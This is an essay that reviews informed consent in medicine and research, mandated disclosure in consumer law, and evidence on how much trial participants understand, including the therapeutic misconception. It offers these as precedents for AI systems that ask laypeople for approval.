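# Informed consent and mandated disclosure as precedents for AI systems that ask laypeople for approval

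## What are consent and disclosure rules meant to achieve?

Informed consent is permission that a competent person gives voluntarily after being told, and understanding, what matters to the decision. Doctors need it before they operate, and researchers before they enrol anyone in a trial. Mandated disclosure, its counterpart in commerce, is a legal rule that makes one party give the other specified information before a decision, as when a lender must state the cost of a loan. Both rest on the idea that a layperson can decide sensibly about an expert's proposal if the expert first supplies the right information. Both took their modern form in the twentieth century, largely through court judgments in medicine and statutes in consumer law.

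The facts in *Canterbury v. Spence* (1972), a ruling by the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court, show what is at stake. In December 1958 Jerry Canterbury, a nineteen-year-old FBI typist, developed severe pain between his shoulder blades. William Spence, a neurosurgeon, suspected a ruptured disc and told him that he would need a laminectomy, an operation that removes the back part of a vertebra. Canterbury did not object or ask what it involved. His mother asked by telephone whether the operation was serious, and Spence answered that it was no more so than any other. She signed a consent form after the surgery was over. The next day Canterbury fell from his hospital bed, and within hours he had lost the use of his lower body. Nine years later he still needed crutches. Spence testified that about one laminectomy in a hundred could be expected to end in paralysis even without a fall, and that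 he thought it bad practice to tell patients this because it might deter them from surgery they needed.

Writers on medical ethics usually divide consent into five elements. *Participants' understanding of informed consent in clinical trials over three decades* (Tam, Huy and colleagues, 2015) lists them as voluntariness, capacity, disclosure, understanding and decision. Voluntariness means that nobody coerces the person, and nobody coerced Canterbury. Capacity is the ability to take in the information and decide. Canterbury presumably had it in the everyday sense, but at nineteen he was legally a minor, so his mother's agreement mattered. Disclosure failed because Spence left out the risk of paralysis. Without that information, Canterbury could not understand the risk or see how it bore on his own situation, which Tam and colleagues count as part of understanding. The decision consisted only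 of Canterbury raising no objection and his mother signing a form after the operation.

### The leading cases and codes

Early judges asked only whether the patient had agreed. In January 1908 Mary Schloendorff entered New York Hospital with a stomach complaint. By her account, she agreed to an examination under ether but repeatedly told the staff that there must be no operation. Surgeons removed a tumour while she was unconscious, gangrene developed in her arm, and she lost some of her fingers. The doctors disputed her story, but the judges had to assume it was true for the appeal. In *Schloendorff v. Society of New York Hospital* (1914), Judge Benjamin Cardozo of the New York Court of Appeals wrote that every adult of sound mind has "a right to determine what shall be done with his own body", so a surgeon who operates without consent commits an assault. Schloendorff still lost, because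 she had sued the hospital and the court held that the surgeons were independent professionals responsible for their own wrongs. Cardozo considered the operation wrong because she had forbidden it, and his reasoning did not depend on how much she knew about it.

Knowledge became part of the consent requirement through rules for medical research. In 1947, after the trial of Nazi doctors who had experimented on prisoners, the judges at Nuremberg issued a code whose first principle made voluntary consent essential. It also required that subjects know and comprehend enough to reach "an understanding and enlightened decision" (quoted in Faden and Beauchamp, *The Concepts of Informed Consent and Competence*, 1986). The phrase "informed consent" appeared in an American malpractice case, *Salgo v. Leland Stanford etc. Bd. Trustees* (1957). Martin Salgo had sued Stanford University's hospital and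 a physician there after an aortogram, an X-ray of the body's main artery, left him paralysed. The California Court of Appeal referred to the full disclosure of facts necessary to an informed consent. The World Medical Association adopted the Declaration of Helsinki, its ethical rules for medical research, in 1964. Two years later, the US Food and Drug Administration drew on both Helsinki and Nuremberg to define informed consent in drug trials.

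This still left open how much a doctor had to say. Most American courts of the period required doctors to tell patients what doctors in the community ordinarily told them. A patient who sued therefore needed another doctor to testify that the silence departed from normal practice. The D.C. Circuit rejected this rule in Canterbury's case. The judges doubted that any real custom existed and worried that a habit of saying nothing would pass for one. Their deeper objection was that letting the profession decide what patients hear in effect gives it a choice that belongs to the patient.

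Under the judges' new test, a doctor must disclose a risk when a reasonable person in the patient's position would be likely to attach significance to it in deciding whether to go ahead. Medical witnesses still establish what the dangers are and how often they occur, but a layperson can judge whether a one per cent chance of paralysis would matter to a man with a sore back. Doctors need not disclose every remote risk, or risks that everyone knows about, such as infection. They may proceed without consent in an emergency, and they may withhold information that would itself harm the patient, but not merely because the patient might refuse treatment. A patient who sues must also show that a prudent person, properly informed, would have declined the treatment. Canterbury won a new trial but lost the case. *Inspiration of Informed Consent Dead at 78*, an obituary from AORN, the US association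 of operating-room nurses, reports that the jury thought he had undercut his own claim by agreeing to a second operation after the first had left him partly paralysed.

The difference between the two tests decided the outcome of a later British case. Nadine Montgomery, a small woman with diabetes, was expecting a large baby. Diabetic mothers run a 9 to 10 per cent risk that the baby's shoulders will get stuck in the pelvis during birth. Montgomery said more than once that she was worried about the baby's size, but her obstetrician did not mention this risk. The chance of grave injury to the child was far smaller, and the obstetrician believed that most women told about the risk of stuck shoulders would ask for a caesarean section, which she did not think was in their interests. The baby's shoulders got stuck. The umbilical cord was wholly or partly blocked for twelve minutes, and the boy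 has cerebral palsy.

The Scottish courts dismissed the claim, mainly because a responsible body of doctors would also have kept quiet. In *Montgomery v Lanarkshire Health Board* (2015), the UK Supreme Court reversed them and openly adopted an approach that English judges had already been applying without fully acknowledging it. The British test goes further than the American one. A risk is material if a reasonable person in the patient's position would attach significance to it, or if the doctor knows or ought to know that this particular patient would. The judges took the second part of this test from an Australian case about a woman already blind in one eye, for whom a risk to the other eye meant far more than it would to most people. They added that percentages alone cannot settle what is material, and that neither "bombarding the patient with technical information" nor collecting a signature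 fulfils the doctor's duty.

The duty to inform patients concerns the doctor's conduct. A doctor must take reasonable care to make the patient aware of the risks and explain them in terms the patient can understand. If a patient misunderstands a good explanation, as trial participants often do, the doctor has probably still done all that the law requires.

### Disclosure in consumer law

In the United States the model statute is the Truth in Lending Act of 1968. Before it, lenders quoted the price of credit in ways that borrowers could not compare. A lender might advertise 6 per cent on a one-year loan of $1,000, add $60 to the debt, and collect $1,060 in twelve equal instalments. Because the borrower repays the loan monthly, and so has only about half the money on average, the true annual rate is nearly 11 per cent. The Act requires lenders to state the finance charge and an annual percentage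 rate, calculated by a common method, before the borrower is bound, but it does not cap the rate.

Corren (2023), in *The Consent Burden in Consumer and Digital Markets*, explains the theory behind such laws before arguing against it. In theory, when firms disclose their terms, buyers can compare them, choose better, and leave firms whose terms are poor. Firms that want to keep their customers then have to improve. If this works, the state need not decide what a fair loan looks like or dictate its terms, because buyers can discipline firms by refusing. Regulators like the approach because it is cheap and seems unintrusive.

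Mandated disclosure works only if enough buyers read the terms, understand them and can buy elsewhere. Critics such as Ben-Shahar and Schneider (2011), in *The Failure of Mandated Disclosure*, argue that in practice it neither informs people nor improves their decisions.

Medical consent also differs from consumer disclosure in the relationship between the parties and the other protections available. The D.C. Circuit based the doctor's duty to inform on the patient's almost complete dependence and on a trust beyond that of ordinary dealings between buyer and seller. The doctor must also treat the patient skilfully, so a surgeon who explains every risk and then operates badly is still liable. A disclosure statute may leave the buyer with little other protection. For example, a lender who states the rate correctly has satisfied the Truth in Lending Act even if the loan is a terrible one for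 that borrower.

### Two senses of consent

Faden and Beauchamp argue that people use "informed consent" to mean two different things. One is autonomous authorisation, which occurs when a person who substantially understands a proposal, and is substantially free of control by others, intentionally authorises a professional to carry it out. Authorising means giving someone else the right to act and taking on some of the responsibility for what they do, and the person must realise they are doing this. A patient who merely submits to the doctor's orders has not given permission in this sense.

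In the other, institutional sense, informed consent means whatever satisfies the rules in force at a hospital or under a statute, which may require a form, a witness, a waiting period or a minimum age. Faden and Beauchamp imagine a nineteen-year-old, Carol, who gives a kidney to her badly injured twin after long thought and detailed talks with the transplant team. She has authorised the operation as fully as anyone could, but in a state where the age of consent to surgery is twenty-one, she has not given informed consent in the institutional sense. Conversely, under a North Carolina statute that they describe, a signed form was valid if a reasonable person would have understood it, whether or not the patient did. A patient whom nobody had informed could also count as consenting if a reasonable person would have agreed when told.

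They still see some value in the rules, since a hospital can check for a form or a witness but has no comparable way to check for autonomy. They propose judging one set of rules better than another if it produces more real authorisations, wrongly rejects fewer of them, and certifies fewer empty ones. An institution may depart from the standard because of cost or for patients' welfare, but whoever defends the departure carries the burden of proof.

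Miller and Wertheimer (2011), in *The Fair Transaction Model of Informed Consent*, reject autonomous authorisation as the standard for consent to clinical research. Nir Eyal explains their reasoning in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Informed Consent*. If researchers treat people fairly and give them a real opportunity to understand, the consent can be valid even when comprehension stays poor. This is persuasive when the listener is at fault, as with a patient who ignores a simple explanation she could easily have followed. It is weaker when the matter is too complicated for anyone to explain to a layperson, because it is then hard to say what opportunity to understand the person had. Eyal also notes a common intuition that a doctor who sees that a patient has misunderstood a crucial risk should at least try again to explain it, however good the original explanation was.

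### What consent does

Philosophers have offered many reasons for requiring consent, and Eyal's list runs to seven. Three practical jobs recur in the cases.

Consent respects a person's authority to decide. Doctors must comply when a Jehovah's Witness refuses a blood transfusion, even though the patient may die without it. Concern for the patient's health cannot explain that rule. The usual explanation is that the decision belongs to the patient. For the same reason, Schloendorff's surgeons would have wronged her even if the operation had gone perfectly.

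Consent also protects the person's welfare. The D.C. Circuit said the purpose of the disclosure rule is to protect patients from consequences they would have avoided had they known of them. In research, requiring consent protects participants from investigators who care more about the science, or their careers, than about the people in the trial.

The remaining purpose is to shift responsibility to the person who consents. The UK Supreme Court wanted the law to treat patients as adults capable of "accepting responsibility for the taking of risks affecting their own lives", and suggested that patients who had accepted it might be less likely to sue. Corren sees the same shift in consumer markets as a burden, because the individual has to gather the information, make the decision and bear the loss if it goes wrong, while the firm points to the click on "I agree".

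These purposes require very different levels of understanding from the person. Authority requires little, at least for refusals, since current practice forbids doctors to force treatment even on a patient who refuses because of a simple mistake. Protection requires a great deal, because people cannot deliberately avoid a danger they don't understand. Under rules like North Carolina's, shifting responsibility requires little more than a signature. A consent procedure can therefore still relieve the doctor or the firm of liability when it no longer protects anybody.

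The same issues arise when an AI system asks for approval. A principal is the person for whom someone else acts and whose approval they seek. The patient is the doctor's principal, and a user may be an AI system's principal. Intent alignment is the aim that an AI system should try to do what its principal wants. Value alignment is the more ambitious aim that the system should itself have, or have learned, the right values or the principal's deeper values. A system built for intent alignment will sometimes have to ask before it acts, and the more capable it is, the more often it will ask about actions the principal cannot evaluate. The principal then depends, as Canterbury did, on the asker's account of the risks.

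## How much do patients and trial participants understand of what they approve?

Most of the evidence on how much people understand of what they approve comes from clinical trials, where researchers explain a study and can question people after they sign. Tam and colleagues gathered 103 studies of this understanding, found in searches up to October 2013. The studies covered 135 groups of participants, a third of them in cancer research. Some participants were parents deciding for a child. The table gives the average share who understood each element.

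| Element | Share who understood | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Freedom to withdraw at any time | 75.8% | 70.6–80.3 |
| Being in a research study | 74.7% | 68.8–79.8 |
| Participation is voluntary | 74.7% | 67.9–80.5 |
| Potential benefits | 74.0% | 65.0–81.3 |
| Purpose of the study | 69.6% | 63.5–75.1 |
| Potential risks and side-effects | 67.0% | 57.4–75.4 |
| Confidentiality | 66.2% | 55.3–75.7 |
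| Other treatment available on withdrawal | 64.1% | 53.7–73.4 |
| The study compares treatments | 62.9% | 45.5–77.5 |
| Able to name at least one risk | 54.9% | 43.3–65.0 |
| Placebo (a dummy treatment) | 53.3% | 38.4–67.6 |
| Randomisation (chance decides who gets which treatment) | 52.1% | 41.3–62.7 |

Each row covers only one element. In a single group with these scores, at most 52 per cent could have understood every element, and the share would be much lower if different people missed different elements.

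Tam and colleagues pooled the results with a random-effects model. The model assumes that the true figure varies between studies, because their trials, participants and questions differ, and it estimates the average. Each study's weight is proportional to 1/(v + τ²), where v is the study's sampling variance, which shrinks as the sample grows, and τ² measures how much the true figures vary between studies. When τ² is much larger than v, a study of a few dozen people counts for almost as much as the largest, which had 1,789.

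Results differed significantly between the studies on every element, and Tam and colleagues acknowledge advice that such studies are better described individually than combined. The interval for randomisation measures uncertainty about the average, so it does not show where any particular trial is likely to fall. *The reality of informed consent* (Pietrzykowski and Smilowska, 2021) reviewed 14 studies that had tested knowledge by questionnaire. The share of people who understood randomisation ranged from 10 per cent among rheumatology patients in Argentina to 96 per cent in one subgroup of Americans screened for an HIV vaccine trial.

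Pietrzykowski and Smilowska conclude that only a small minority of participants understood randomisation, placebo and risk. But in their own table, about half or more of the participants understood randomisation in most of the studies that tested it. Their review does not independently confirm Tam's earlier review, because twelve of the fourteen studies it covers are also in Tam's.

Tam and colleagues found no significant improvement over 30 years in participants' understanding of any element of consent. They suggest that comprehension may have reached its ceiling, that trials may have become more complicated, that researchers may not have tried hard enough, or that the analysis lacked the statistical power to detect a gain. A ceiling near 75 per cent is hard to believe when some studies report that more than 90 per cent of participants understood their freedom to withdraw. Low power is a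 plausible explanation for placebo, which only 15 studies tested, but a less plausible one for freedom to withdraw, which 79 studies tested. An updated meta-analysis might have helped to settle the question, but *PLoS ONE* retracted it (*Retraction*, 2025).

### What people grasp and what they miss

On average, people understand best what they are free to do and least how the experiment works. They also find it easier to acknowledge that risks exist than to name one.

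Laypeople can understand randomisation. Brandberg, Akre and Bergenmar (2025), in *Knowledge and understanding of information after taking decision to participate or not*, surveyed Swedish men with locally advanced prostate cancer whose doctors had invited them to join a trial that assigned patients at random to surgery or radiotherapy. A surgeon and an oncologist had both explained the trial to them. The questionnaire went to 43 men who had joined and 57 who had declined, and 80 of the 100 replied. More than 80 per cent understood randomisation, the aim of the trial and their right to refuse. Fewer than 40 per cent knew that the trial treatments were not standard and that nobody had proved them to be the best. Only 12 per cent answered correctly when asked whether the trial carried added risks or discomforts.

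Brandberg and colleagues scored "unsure" as wrong, so the 88 per cent marked wrong did not all believe that the trial was free of extra risk. The question came from the Quality of Informed Consent survey (QuIC), a general questionnaire for cancer trials. In this trial, radiotherapy was the standard treatment and surgery the experimental one, but both had serious side-effects, so a man choosing between them might reasonably wonder what extra risk the trial itself added.

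Other groups have done badly on the same point. *Informed Consent: What Must Be Disclosed and What Must Be Understood?* (Millum and Bromwich, 2021) cites a 2001 survey of American cancer patients in which 64 per cent failed to recognise that a trial carried risks beyond those of standard care. Pietrzykowski and Smilowska reviewed a study of another 50 American cancer patients, nearly all of whom knew that they could withdraw, but only 20 per cent of whom understood the added risk. All three surveys used QuIC, so the wording of the question may explain some of the failure. Some of it probably reflects the therapeutic misconception, in which participants fail to grasp that research is run to produce general knowledge rather than to give individually chosen care.

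Participants' circumstances also affect their scores. Tam and colleagues found that less educated participants were less likely to understand randomisation, placebo and freedom to withdraw, and that critically ill patients were less likely to be able to name a risk. Participants in low-income countries were less likely to understand that they could refuse or leave. In a malaria vaccine trial in Mali, 85 per cent of urban participants but only 21 per cent of rural ones understood that participation was voluntary. Tam and colleagues suggest that some patients dare not refuse for fear of their doctor's disapproval. If so, patients who answer that they cannot refuse may be describing their situation accurately, and a clearer leaflet would not change their answer.

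Far fewer of these studies concern ordinary treatment than clinical trials. Pietrzykowski and Smilowska doubt that patients in routine care understand more than trial participants, because researchers probably explain more thoroughly than busy clinicians. This is plausible, but they did not test it in their review.

### How researchers measure comprehension

Researchers do not agree on what counts as understanding. *Measuring and evaluating participant understanding of consent processes in clinical trials* (Faisal, Wade and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 148 studies and found that the term covered factual recall, knowledge, perception and even satisfaction.

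Asking people whether they feel informed is a poor substitute for testing what they understand. In the Argentine study, 51.4 per cent of participants rated their own knowledge of the trial as high, but only 14.3 per cent scored high when tested. Patients and relatives interviewed for *Piloting an ICU follow-up clinic*, a study of intensive care, mostly felt well informed about the trial they had joined, though several could not remember the consent conversation at all.

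Measured understanding also depends on the form of the question. Recognition questions offer answers to choose from, so guessing inflates the scores. If half the participants know the answer to a true-or-false question and the rest guess at random, about 75 per cent will get it right. Tam and colleagues found that open-ended questions, which require people to produce the answer themselves, led to lower scores on the purpose of the study, voluntariness, freedom to withdraw and naming a risk. They think these lower scores may be closer to the truth. But open-ended questions are biased too, because they penalise people who understand something but express it badly.

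Someone who answers a question correctly may only be remembering the wording of the consent document. *Evaluation of the quality of informed consent in a vaccine field trial*, a South African study, tried to measure recall and understanding separately. It tested recall with nine questions in which one of three answers exactly reflected the consent document, and understanding with eight statements for which participants had to choose the right interpretation. The paper acknowledges that the two categories overlap.

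Faisal and colleagues also asked how well researchers had checked the tests themselves. A good instrument should be reliable, meaning that it gives similar results when repeated or when different people score it, and valid, meaning that it measures what its designers intend. Only three instruments had high-quality evidence on both:

- The Digitised Informed Consent Comprehension Questionnaire, developed in The Gambia for people who may not read. An interviewer reads the questions aloud in a local language, which takes about 22 minutes.
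- The Participatory and Informed Consent measure, with which a researcher scores a recording or transcript of the recruitment discussion. This takes 56 minutes.
- The Process and Quality of Informed Consent tool, with which observers rate how well someone conducts a consent conversation. Its developer tested it on scripted videos with volunteer actors.

Only the Gambian questionnaire uses questions put directly to participants. QuIC, the most widely used instrument, takes about seven minutes, and Faisal and colleagues suspect that its speed explains its popularity. They describe its quality as low in one place and moderate in another. When the same people took it twice, the agreement between their scores was 0.66 to 0.77, where 1 is perfect agreement; the Gambian questionnaire reached 0.94. QuIC's weakness is a reason to distrust small differences between scores and to examine any single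 item closely, such as the Swedish 12 per cent, but it does not show that participants understood more than they appeared to.

### Does forgetting explain the low scores?

Researchers have tested people's understanding anywhere from minutes to years after consent. A late test also measures memory, and Faisal and colleagues warn that it cannot show what someone understood during the original discussion. *Patient and Proxy Recall After Providing Written or Oral Informed Consent* describes a trial in Geneva whose patients had a median age of 83. Thirty days after consent, 32 per cent of the patients or relatives who answered did not know that the patient was in the trial. In *Informed consent for research obtained during the intensive care unit stay*, 80 per cent of 44 patients recognised about ten days later that they had been in a trial, but only 32 per cent could also recall its purpose and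 risk. The patients who recalled all of this were more likely to have read the leaflet or asked a question before signing.

Failing a recall test does not prove that a patient's decision was uninformed, because people can use a fact to decide and later forget it. Suppose a surgeon tells two patients that an operation carries a 1 per cent risk of paralysis. A month later, one remembers the risk as 10 per cent and the other remembers no risk at all. The first patient is further from the correct number but still remembers what mattered to the decision, which is that the operation could cause paralysis. Even the second may have weighed the risk properly and accepted it before forgetting it.

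Forgetting cannot fully explain poor understanding, however. Tam and colleagues found that participants tested later scored lower on only two elements, confidentiality and naming a risk. *Assessment of the understanding of informed consent including participants' experiences*, an Irish study, found no link between QuIC scores and time since consent, though with only 15 participants it could easily have missed one. In an Italian study that Pietrzykowski and Smilowska reviewed, participants did not have to rely on memory because they could look up the answers in the consent form. Their scores on questions about the study's benefits still ranged from about 35 to 97 per cent, depending on whether they found the right passage.

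*Exploring understanding of "understanding"* (Beskow and Weinfurt, 2019) reports a larger test of the same kind. In a national online survey, American adults read a consent form for a biobank, which stores samples and health data for later research, and then took a short quiz. Anyone who missed a question reread the relevant passage and answered another question on the same topic. About a third still got something wrong.

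### Do low scores make consent invalid?

Millum and Bromwich describe a standard view on which consent is valid only if the person understands the information that the asker had a duty to disclose. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives a similar definition as the usual one, under which the person "understands fully all that has been disclosed". Under the Declaration of Helsinki, doctors must make sure that a potential participant has understood the information before seeking consent. CIOMS, an international body of medical science organisations, lists 26 items that researchers must explain, plus nine for particular circumstances, and requires "adequate" understanding of them.

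If valid consent requires comprehension, a large share of trials would be proceeding without valid consent from many participants. Sreenivasan (2007), in *Does Informed Consent to Research Require Comprehension?*, argues that this standard view mistakes an ethical aspiration for a minimum standard, makes investigators wholly responsible for comprehension, and would force many otherwise ethical studies to stop. But a rule is not shown to be wrong because it would stop those studies, and the objection also needs a reason why less understanding would be enough.

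Millum and Bromwich compare two imaginary trials. In both, a researcher tells a participant that a drug has risks A and B and may have others that nobody knows about. The participant understands this and agrees. In the first trial, the researcher has told him everything she knows. In the second, she also knows about risk C but withholds it. His consent seems valid in the first trial and invalid in the second, even though he understands the same things in both. Millum and Bromwich conclude that her silence invalidates his consent because it gives her illegitimate control over his decision.

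They conclude that disclosure and understanding are separate requirements. The researcher must disclose what she knows, has reason to think relevant, and judges the participant would reasonably expect to hear. The participant needs to understand only that he is being asked for consent, how to give or refuse it, and what he is permitting others to do. Someone can consent to having a needle put into his arm without understanding the risks, but not without realizing that the nurse is asking for his permission.

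The argument shows that valid consent does not require knowledge of every risk, but it is less convincing about risks that the researcher disclosed and the participant did not take in. The man in the first trial knows that he is gambling on unknown dangers, while a man who missed a serious known risk may think that he is not gambling at all. Millum and Bromwich themselves add that researchers who keep using explanations they know to be ineffective, when better ones are available, may be exercising the same illegitimate control as those who stay silent.

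Some participants do not meet even Millum and Bromwich's lower standard. In Tam's pooled figures, about a quarter did not understand that participation was voluntary, and a person who does not know this does not know how to refuse. Some had probably forgotten by the time they were tested, but Millum and Bromwich's suggestion that the number of invalid consents may be "quite small" is hard to accept without better evidence.

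Millum and Bromwich recognise a separate duty to help people decide well, which becomes stricter as the stakes rise. They imagine Billy, who has epilepsy and is about to join an early trial of a device implanted in the brain. The doctor explains everything, but Billy stares out of the window, skims the form and asks nothing. He may understand enough to permit the operation, but they think it would be wrong to enrol him while he probably does not understand the serious risks. Cases like his are a reason to test comprehension before a dangerous procedure, when there is still time to correct a misunderstanding.

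Experts find it hard to keep to a fixed standard of understanding when people fail it. Before their biobank survey, Beskow and Weinfurt asked a panel of ethicists, researchers and research participants which facts a person must understand for consent to be valid. At least 70 per cent agreed on each item in a short list. After the panel saw how many people would fail, more than 30 per cent of respondents said that people who missed some of those items should still be allowed to enrol. "We all kinda backed down," one panellist said. In later interviews with about half the panel, more than three-quarters still wanted some minimum, but most would set it low for a biobank because the risk to participants is small. Several added that participants did not need to understand as much because other bodies had already reviewed the research.

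## Why do trial participants mistake research for personal care?

People can pass a comprehension test and still misunderstand the trial they have joined. In the early 1980s, Paul Appelbaum, Loren Roth and Charles Lidz interviewed patients in psychiatric drug trials. The trials assigned patients at random, some to a placebo or no treatment, and neither the patients nor their doctors knew who was getting what. Many patients still believed that someone had picked their medication because it was best for them. The three researchers named this the therapeutic misconception in 1982.

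PsychiatryOnline's *Therapeutic Misconception* (2021), a report of Appelbaum's lecture looking back on the work, describes one of these patients. She was twenty-five, had been to college, and had joined a trial comparing two drugs and a placebo for borderline personality disorder. She knew that the researchers wanted to find out which treatment worked best. Without prompting, she described the three groups and said that assignment would be random and double-blind. When the interviewer asked how the researchers would select her own medication, she said she had no idea but hoped it wasn't by chance, and supposed that each person would probably get the medication they needed. The interviewer then asked what "random" meant. She correctly compared it to a lottery, wondered aloud whether this study worked that way, and concluded that it did not.

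The participant would have scored full marks on a test that asked her to define randomisation. She understood the idea but did not apply it to herself, which some writers on consent call a failure of appreciation. Her reasoning was understandable, because doctors do not normally choose a patient's medicine at random.

Other participants made the same mistake. *False hopes and best data* (Appelbaum, Roth and colleagues, 1987) reports a survey of 88 participants in psychiatric research. Sixty per cent did not know that assignment was random, 44 per cent did not realise that they might get a placebo, and half thought the doctors would adjust their dose to suit them. Even people who understood randomisation, placebos and double-blinding often still expected to get the treatment most likely to help them.

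### What counts as the misconception?

Researchers have never agreed on one definition of therapeutic misconception. *Method for a Study of Therapeutic Misconception* (Grisso, 2002) describes the two beliefs that Appelbaum and Lidz came to look for. One is that the participant's own needs will determine the treatment or dose, when the study's design does not allow this. The other is an expectation of medical benefit that is unreasonable because the benefit is medically impossible or the study's methods rule it out.

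Henderson, Churchill and colleagues (2007), in *Clinical Trials and Medical Care*, proposed a narrower definition after a workshop of specialists that included Lidz. Under this definition, a person has the misconception if they do not understand that "the defining purpose of clinical research is to produce generalizable knowledge", whether or not participants might also benefit. The definition leaves out inflated hopes of benefit because someone can have them and still understand what research is for.

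Even the specialists disagreed about the purpose of a clinical trial. They considered a test question that asked whether a study aims to help only the patients in it, only future patients, or both. They all rejected the first answer but split over the other two. Henderson and colleagues also cite a survey in which 20 per cent of oncologists thought the main societal purpose of clinical trials was to ensure that participants got state-of-the-art therapy. A patient whose answer is marked wrong may therefore share their doctor's view.

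*Misunderstanding in Clinical Research* (Horng and Grady, 2003) uses three imaginary patients to distinguish the misconception from two things that resemble it. All three patients have advanced colon cancer and want to join a phase 1 trial, an early study that tests how much of a new drug people can safely take. Past trials suggest a 5 per cent chance of benefit.

- Mark thinks the trial is meant to shrink his tumour and that the research doctors have his best interests in mind. He has the therapeutic misconception.
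- Susan knows that the trial is looking for the highest safe dose and that her own dose may be too low to work or high enough to make her very ill. She still puts her chance of benefit at about 30 per cent. Horng and Grady call this therapeutic misestimation.
- Thomas understands both the purpose and the odds, and hopes to be one of the lucky 5 per cent. This is therapeutic optimism, and they see nothing wrong with it.

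Mark also guesses 30 per cent, so survey questions about the odds alone would not distinguish him from Susan. His error is more serious because he is agreeing to something other than what the researchers propose. Misestimation matters when it is large or concerns something the person especially values. Horng and Grady give the example of a cellist who expects a 10 per cent chance of losing his hearing when the real figure is 90 per cent.

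### How common is it?

Some researchers suspected that the early results reflected psychiatric illness, so Appelbaum, Lidz and Grisso interviewed 225 volunteers from 44 studies, most of which were on conditions such as cancer, heart disease, arthritis and depression. They judged that 62 per cent of the volunteers held at least one of the two beliefs. The volunteers had on average fourteen years of schooling. Forgetting explains little of the result, because the interviews took place within a week of consent, usually on the same day.

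The scoring rules explain more. Under Grisso's instructions, raters had to count any clear sign of the misconception, even if the person also described randomisation correctly. Without that rule they would have missed the young woman in the 1982 research, but it also led them to count people who were merely wavering. The rule on benefit was strict too. If a trial compared an unproven drug with one already on the market, raters generally had to treat any expected benefit as unreasonable, presumably because the patient could have had the marketed drug anyway. When an interviewer asks how they might be better off, few patients would think to compare the trial with taking the marketed drug outside it.

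Another finding from the same project depends less on such judgements. Lidz, Appelbaum and colleagues (2004), in *Therapeutic misconception and the appreciation of risks in clinical trials*, listed every risk or disadvantage that 155 participants in 40 trials mentioned. Nearly a quarter mentioned none, although the interviewers asked directly. Most of the others mentioned side-effects, and only 13.5 per cent of participants named any drawback of the research design itself, such as randomisation, placebos or a fixed protocol. These features can keep a doctor from doing what is best for an individual patient.

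In 2012 Appelbaum, Lidz and their collaborators published a questionnaire to replace the long interviews. Its ten items give a total score from 10 to 50, and a higher score means more misconception. They tested it on 220 trial participants at four American medical centres. According to PsychiatryOnline, 50.5 per cent showed the misconception on at least one of three dimensions: 35 per cent on benefit, 24.5 per cent on individualised care and 15 per cent on the purpose of the study. The counts behind these percentages imply a base of 200 people, not 220. The rate depends heavily on the definition, and counting only misconceptions about purpose, as Henderson and colleagues do, might put it nearer 15 per cent than 50.

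A study of phase 1 cancer trials found a higher rate of confusion. Rebecca Pentz of Emory University and her colleagues asked 95 patients whether their trial was meant to help research or to help them personally, and whether the study or their own physician decided the treatment. Fox News' *Cancer trial participants may have misconceptions* reports that only 31 got both right. The researchers also judged that 89 of the 95 misestimated the risks and benefits, and 59 put their chance of some benefit at 70 per cent or more. But 29 patients expected to do worse than the rest of the group and joined anyway, which Pentz could not explain.

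### Do researchers misread the answers?

Scott Kim, a psychiatrist, thinks that much of the apparent misconception comes from experts taking patients too literally. His team studied people deciding about a Parkinson's disease trial in which half the participants would receive gene transfer into the brain and half would have sham surgery, with a hole drilled in the head but nothing implanted. Relias Media's *Therapeutic misconception not well understood* reports that 83 per cent correctly answered 50 per cent when interviewers asked about a participant's chances of being in either group. When the interviewers asked "What do you think your chances are", only 55 per cent gave the right number. The rest gave no number and instead said, for example, that they would be disappointed not to get "the real thing".

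People who had given the right number for themselves made the same kinds of remark, so this may not be the same mistake as the young woman's. Kim compares them to sports fans who say their struggling team has a good chance on Saturday. The fans know the league table and say this out of loyalty.

In *The culture of faith and hope*, Sulmasy, Astrow and colleagues (2010) asked 45 people in early cancer trials how likely they were to benefit and why they thought so. The median answer ranged from 50 to 80 per cent, depending on the wording of the question. Many gave high figures even though they reported that staff had told them few patients would benefit. They explained that they believed positive thinking improves the odds, that they saw cancer as a battle, or that they had faith in God or science.

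Questions about purpose are ambiguous too, since "Is the trial mostly intending to help you?" can sound like a question about why you joined. *Could the high prevalence of therapeutic misconception partly be a measurement problem?* (Kim, Wilson and De Vries, 2015) reports an online study in which laypeople read a description of a phase 1 trial for amyotrophic lateral sclerosis, a fatal nerve disease. Among those who read the purpose question as the researchers meant it, only 2.5 per cent showed the therapeutic misconception. Of those who appeared to have it, 91.4 per cent had read the question differently. But these respondents were not deciding whether to enter a trial, so they had less reason to confuse it with treatment.

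Abernethy, Campbell and colleagues (2021), in *Reassessing the measurement and presence of therapeutic misconception*, met that objection by questioning 98 real phase 1 patients. Pentz was one of the researchers, so she was in effect rechecking her own result. The interviewers asked what the trial was mostly intended to do, then asked whether the patient had taken that question to be about the study's official purpose or their own reasons for joining. Only 12 patients (about 12 per cent) definitely had the misconception, compared with 68 per cent in the team's earlier study of a similar group.

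The true drop is probably smaller. Another 24 patients were unsure what one or both questions meant, and if all of them had the misconception, the rate would be about 37 per cent. The earlier study also asked who decides the treatment, and patients could fail on that question alone, whereas the 2021 interviewers classified people only by their view of the trial's purpose.

*How not to test the prevalence of therapeutic misconception* (Appelbaum, 2016), an editorial on another study by Kim's group, rejected the idea that the high rates are measurement error. Kim's criticism is strong where the evidence consists of participants' hopeful percentage estimates or a single question about the trial's purpose, so the highest published rates for phase 1 trials should be read with caution. It does less to explain participants' false claims about how their trials worked. Some told interviewers that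 doctors would adjust their dose, and one woman considered whether her study used a lottery and decided that it didn't.

### Why do more facts not dislodge the belief?

In *Why Is Therapeutic Misconception So Prevalent?* (2015), Lidz, Appelbaum and four colleagues argue that participants mistake research for personal care mainly because they and the researchers come to the trial with different frames. A frame is the background picture into which a person fits new information. Researchers see a design for testing whether a treatment works, while participants see their own illness and the next step in treating it. The paper treats poor disclosure and incompetent participants as lesser causes.

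A participant who believes the trial is personal care can interpret nearly any fact about it to fit that belief. Grisso's coding instructions mention people who said that everyone in the study got the same treatment. Some of them meant that everyone was getting the best treatment, although the statement sounded like an accurate description of a standard protocol.

The setting encourages the mistake, because patients often hear about a trial from their regular doctor, in the hospital where they receive ordinary care. Appelbaum thinks investigators rarely or never set out to deceive, but he points out that they avoid the word "experiment" and give trials names such as BEST, MAGIC and MIRACL.

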